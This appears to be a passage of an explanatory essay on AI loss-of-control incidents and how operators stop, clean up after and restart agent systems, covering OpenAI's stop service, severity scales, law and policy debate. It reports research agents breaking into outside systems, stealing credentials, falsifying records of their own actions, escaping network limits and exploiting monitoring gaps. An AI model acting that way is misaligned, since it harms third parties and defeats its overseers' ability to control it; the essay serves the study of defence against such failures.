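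1. The behaviours appear only in research or controlled tests.
2. Isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same behaviour.
3. Incidents in real use show a consistent pattern across different deployments.
4. Incidents are widespread, with three or more of the behaviours in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.
5. Control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, corrections don't work, and there is large-scale harm with few ways to contain it.

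Applied to three accidents from earlier sections, the definitions give roughly these grades:

| Accident | Apollo Research | IST |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Kiro deletes a cloud environment (2025) | Deviation | Level 2 at most |
| Knight Capital's program floods the market (2012) | Between deviation and bounded loss | Level 0 |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (2026) | Deviation, on the damage known so far | Anywhere from level 1 to level 4 |

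The Knight case fits neither of Apollo's lower grades well, because the damage was large but could have been contained easily by disconnecting the program. It falls outside IST's scale, since SMARS was not an AI system and showed none of the seven behaviours. Stix and colleagues count ordinary malfunctions among the possible causes of a loss of control, so their scale can cover an AI system that fails as SMARS did.

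The July attack is hard to place on IST's scale because it began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, and ended inside another company's working systems. The agents used stolen credentials, and some falsified records of their own actions. Both are signs of level 4, but the level's description doesn't make clear whether an accident must show all the signs or only some.

Apollo's scale grades consequences, while IST's grades behaviour and how widely it occurs. Agents that steal credentials and do little damage get a low grade on Apollo's scale, though they may do far more damage next time. IST's scale is therefore more useful as a warning, and Apollo's is more useful to a government deciding how much emergency help to send.

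Neither scale helps an engineer much during an incident. She can't know how persistent the harm is until she has tried to stop it, and IST's levels depend on evidence from many deployments. She can get a quicker answer by checking which parts of a recovery are still possible: stopping the system, finding everything it has left behind, and undoing what it did.

### Stopping the system

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service for stopping AI models in its research systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Control Room gives each research job an identity number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks whether the job still has permission. To stop a job, a person or a monitoring program tells Control Room to withdraw that permission, and the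 engine then refuses the job's requests.

Stopping a job doesn't depend on the job's own code, which helps in research, where people write many different programs and change them often. If Control Room breaks down, the engine refuses every request until the service returns. A fault can halt harmless research, but nobody can keep a model running by disabling the service that would stop it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

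OpenAI says model output ends within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The delay comes from a cache, which temporarily stores recent permissions so that Control Room does not have to answer every request separately. The company is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

How much harm a system can do in 35 seconds depends on the system. July's agents, posting at their average rate, could have added about six messages or files to their message board. Knight Capital's SMARS, trading at its average rate, would have made about 52,000 trades and lost $6 million.

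The figure also covers only the model's output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process and any jobs the agent has already started may keep running after the process loses access to the model. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, how often it has used Control Room, or how many false alarms have stopped a job.

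#### The time before the instruction

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to stop the job. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a time limit on that decision in August. When monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

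This is a good rule because doubt now leads to a pause. Under it, the staff who let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June would have had to show that nothing was wrong. However, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

The company also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something suspicious. If both steps take the full time allowed, an agent could keep working for an hour after the first sign, plus the 35 seconds.

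Stopping an actual run on 20 September took much longer. An agent in training, which was supposed to have no access to the live internet, reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network's defences. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI's monitoring detected this about 15 minutes later, and a human reviewer began looking at it three minutes after that. The run continued for about two and a half more hours before somebody stopped it by hand. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff confused about whether it was meant to stop.

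Almost 90% of the delay therefore came after a person had started looking at the alert. Control Room might have shortened the delay, since a monitoring program can now trigger a stop directly. A faster switch alone would have made little difference, because the staff weren't sure they should use it.

OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services. Its monitoring had given some of these cases too low a priority. In some, the agent hadn't obtained the information it was looking for, and the monitoring treated this as a sign that it had failed to reach an outside service. The 30-minute rule applies only to alerts with the highest priority, so it may never be applied to a serious case that is mislabeled.

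An operator can lose far more time when there is no alert. On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health-services portal and opened public and private files. Australian authorities said it did not access anyone's personal data. OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity. That was 54 days later, compared with Control Room's 35 seconds. An operator comparing stopping systems should ask how long each one takes from the first harmful action to the last, both on average and in the longest cases.

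### Finding what it left behind

Once the payments company has stopped its coding agent, it still has to find any jobs on other machines, scheduled tasks, logins, keys, and notes or scripts that a later session might use.

Searching one at a time for the accounts and keys an agent has left behind is unreliable. Suppose an agent has created 22 accounts, the number of administrator accounts that OpenAI removed in July, and staff have a 95% chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all 22 is 0.95²², or about 32%. The company can avoid much of this problem by cancelling every login and key on the affected machines and issuing new ones to people who need them. This interrupts legitimate work, but it also removes keys nobody knew about.

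Staff should copy the disks and logs before they clean anything. OpenAI's repair on 5 July wiped the agents' message board, which held some of the best evidence of what the agents were doing.

The logs may also have gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring. An operator can look for such gaps by comparing its logs with records the agent cannot alter, such as a cloud provider's bills or another company's access logs.

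When an agent has entered somebody else's machines, the operator can't search them and has to warn the owner. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. It told the Australian government about the access to the health portal on 10 September, 30 days after discovering it. Until then, the people who ran the portal had no warning from OpenAI to check for anything the agent might have left there.

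### Undoing the damage

A deleted database is easy to restore from a good backup. But if a company keeps backups for 30 days and discovers damage after 54, all its remaining backups contain the damage. It should therefore keep some backups for longer than damage could plausibly go unnoticed, and store them where the agent's login doesn't work.

The order of the work also matters. If staff restore the database before finding all the agent's scheduled tasks, one of those tasks may delete it again.

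Some harm can't be reversed, but people can still limit its consequences. A company can warn a customer whose private messages have leaked, and it can replace a stolen password within minutes. If an incorrect figure has already influenced loan or medical decisions, somebody has to find and review those decisions.

### Deciding whether to restart

After the September incident, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that the halt lasted 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October.

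The company had set two conditions for this. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its network, and it had to test its defences further. It added two independent blocks, either of which should have been enough to prevent the escape, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a compression tool used in much of the web's software. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

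OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, although starting again with a different run means losing a lot of expensive work. Training had already penalised such behaviour without preventing it, and OpenAI had no proof that further penalties would eliminate it.

The length of a halt is poor evidence that the problem is fixed. In July, agents were back on the internet about a day after OpenAI ended a short pause. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and the next escape came in September. The tests before the October restart are better evidence because they found real flaws. But they can't rule out remaining flaws, and agents that found a way out might not report it.

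It matters just as much who decides that the conditions have been met. OpenAI had said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The company makes that judgement itself, and it also loses out by waiting. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses from the pilot review that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when the review came out in October. An operator that wants outsiders to trust a restart can write down the conditions in advance and let somebody else check whether they have been met.

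For long-running agents, OpenAI built a monitor that can pause a single session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. This makes restarting quick and easy, but it relies on the user reading the alert, and many people approve whatever an agent proposes.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty to provide a way to stop an AI system. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that overseers can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe-state requirement suits machines that can't simply be switched off, such as surgical robots. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and disregard its output.

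High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duty was due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

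Most of the agents described so far would fall outside Article 14 even then. The online shop's refund agent and the payments company's coding agent have no obviously high-risk use. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, which is what OpenAI was doing in July. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and the code of practice that helps them comply requires them to assess and reduce the risk of losing control. The European Commission can also ask such a company to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall can't reach copies people have already downloaded.

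California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy they controlled, but the governor vetoed it. The state's later law, SB 53, instead includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify, respond to and report. Members of the US Congress were working to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August 2026, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

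A law that requires a stop button ensures that somebody builds one, but it is harder to write a law that makes people notice a problem in time. The delays in June and September happened because people took too long to notice the problem and decide what to do.

### Copies the operator can't reach

Recovery becomes much harder once copies of a system run on machines that the operator doesn't own. It then depends on the owners of those machines, who may not know they have a copy, may want to keep it, or may live in a country whose government won't help. The same is true of models with published weights and of programs on a blockchain.

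In "Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI" (2025), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND considered an extreme case in which a hostile AI system has spread across the world's computers. He examined three ways to fight it.

One option is to shut down the internet everywhere, which would keep copies of the AI from communicating or spreading. But the internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, so a shutdown would need cooperation from companies and governments around the world. It would also cut off hospitals, banks and the people trying to coordinate the response. Copies could still keep running on the machines they had already reached.

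Another option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, since the resulting electromagnetic pulse can disable electronics over a wide area. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. A pulse strong enough to destroy data centres would also damage the power grid and water supply, and shielded computers might survive it.

The last option is to release other software against the hostile AI. This software could hunt for copies of the AI, or spread through computers and use up the resources the AI needs. But people might be unable to recall this software either, and it would have to outperform the AI.

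Vermeer finds none of the three solutions dependable. The most destructive options could harm people on the scale of the disaster they were meant to prevent and might still fail. His study is most useful as an argument for acting earlier, while the operator still controls every machine that holds a copy.

### Systems that cost too much to stop

An operator with a working off switch may still be unable to afford to use it. Suppose the payments company gradually lets agents run its whole checkout. In the first year, its staff could take over within a day, at a cost of $50,000. Three years later, most of those staff have left, and returning to a manual system would take ten days and cost $2 million in lost sales.

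Now the company discovers a fault with a 10% chance of causing a $10 million loss, which is an expected loss of $1 million. In the first year, the manager would have stopped the agents at once. Three years later, with the same fault and the same switch, stopping costs twice the expected loss, so a manager who compares the two figures will keep the agents running.

The company can make stopping easier by retaining trained staff and by maintaining and regularly using a second way of taking payments. These measures look wasteful in a year when nothing goes wrong. Klarna could reverse course because it could still hire people who knew how to do customer service. Reversing course would be harder in an industry that had stopped training such people.

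"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can fill more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even though nobody chose this outcome.

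Changes in one institution can also weaken the others. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters who want those companies regulated. Replacing people with AI is usually sensible for the company or government that does it, because competitors will do the same. All of this can happen without any AI agent disobeying an instruction, and an off-switch test wouldn't reveal a problem.

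This kind of loss has no clear beginning, so there is no obvious moment to raise an alarm. It is also missing from Apollo's scale, because Stix and colleagues considered human disempowerment too uncertain to include.

The argument depends on people failing to use the power they still have. Citizens could tax AI companies, distribute the income widely and reserve certain decisions for humans, and AI might help them see what was happening. Kulveit and his co-authors worry that people would have to do this through institutions that were already becoming less responsive to them. They describe how the process could work but can't show how likely it is or how fast it would happen. One could check by tracking the share of national income that goes to wages, or by counting the public services that could still run for a week without AI.

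### Disagreement over who may order a stop

On 20 September, a person at OpenAI was looking at the alert and the staff had the power to stop the run, but they weren't sure whether they should. Knight Capital's staff had the same difficulty in 2012.

A single company can solve most of this beforehand by naming the people who may order a stop at any hour, giving each a deputy, and promising not to punish anyone for a false alarm. The promise matters because someone who halts a valuable system for no reason would otherwise be blamed immediately, while someone who waits may turn out to be right.

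The problem is worse between organisations. In July, Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own machines, but it didn't know whom to ask to switch them off. A government may suspect that another country's request to stop is an attempt to slow down a rival. If every party has to agree to a shutdown, the system runs until the most reluctant one agrees.

### Damage that outlasts the system

An operator can regain full control of a system and still be unable to repair what it did. Deaths are the clearest case, but published secrets and money that has passed through too many hands to trace are others. Even a good recovery plan hardly helps with such harms, so the operator has to prevent the action or accept the risk.

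Preventing loss of control starts with what the agent is able to do. Stix and colleagues advise operators to consider everything a tool would allow an agent to do, beyond what the task requires, and to grant only the permissions the task needs.

### Whether ordinary safeguards are enough

People who study AI disagree about whether such measures can prevent a catastrophe. In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned about swarms of more capable agents and called for the industry to coordinate its pace of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI joined the call for a slowdown and, according to NPR, warned that companies don't yet have adequate safeguards to control the most capable systems.

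In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that poorly controlled systems will make too many errors to be good business. In the meantime, people can use methods that already work in other fields, such as monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs. They also want society to become resilient enough to absorb failures it didn't foresee. In their view, restricting AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because a failure at one of them would affect everybody.

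The July attack supports part of their case. It involved a shared service with too much access and a misjudged alert, which are ordinary failures with ordinary remedies. Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion, and the damage was small for an attack by about 700 agents.

However, the argument about slow adoption doesn't cover what happened at OpenAI. The research model did its damage while the company was still testing it and hadn't sold it to anyone, so no cautious customer had a chance to reject it. OpenAI also had more expertise than almost any other operator and strong commercial reasons to avoid the embarrassment, but it had another escape in September, after it had strengthened its defences.

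Luck apparently helped in July too, when many of the agents stopped running before anyone at OpenAI noticed the attack. The agents were working toward a good test score. A more capable group with a different goal might have done more harm with the same access. That is the best reason to take Amodei's warning seriously, but he runs a company that sells these systems, and a slowdown that everyone had to join could protect its position.

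Much of the dispute depends on whether safeguards fail independently. If an operator has three safeguards that each fail independently in 10% of escape attempts, all three fail together in only 0.1% of attempts. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection for this reason. But if 5% of attempts exploit a weakness that defeats all three, the rate is at least 5%, which is at least 50 times as high. On 20 September the network block and the automatic stop both failed, while the monitoring worked. One incident can't show whether the two failures coincided by chance. The weakness that METR and Redwood found is more worrying, because an agent that can hide its actions from the monitoring also makes the 30-minute rule and the 35-second stop useless.

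Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that governments should make loss of control a priority even if the worst case has only a 5% probability. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Both points can be right, since a government doesn't need an exact probability to require backups, limited permissions and tested stop procedures. It does need a better estimate before slowing down a whole industry, because that would also delay any benefits of the technology.

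Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers learned to build systems that reliably pursue what people intend, some would still malfunction, which is a reason to keep such safeguards permanently. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since bridges and aircraft also need inspection for as long as people use them. The remaining dispute is whether people will always get another chance after an inspection fails. People did get another chance after the failures in July and September, when the copies ran on machines that OpenAI could switch off.
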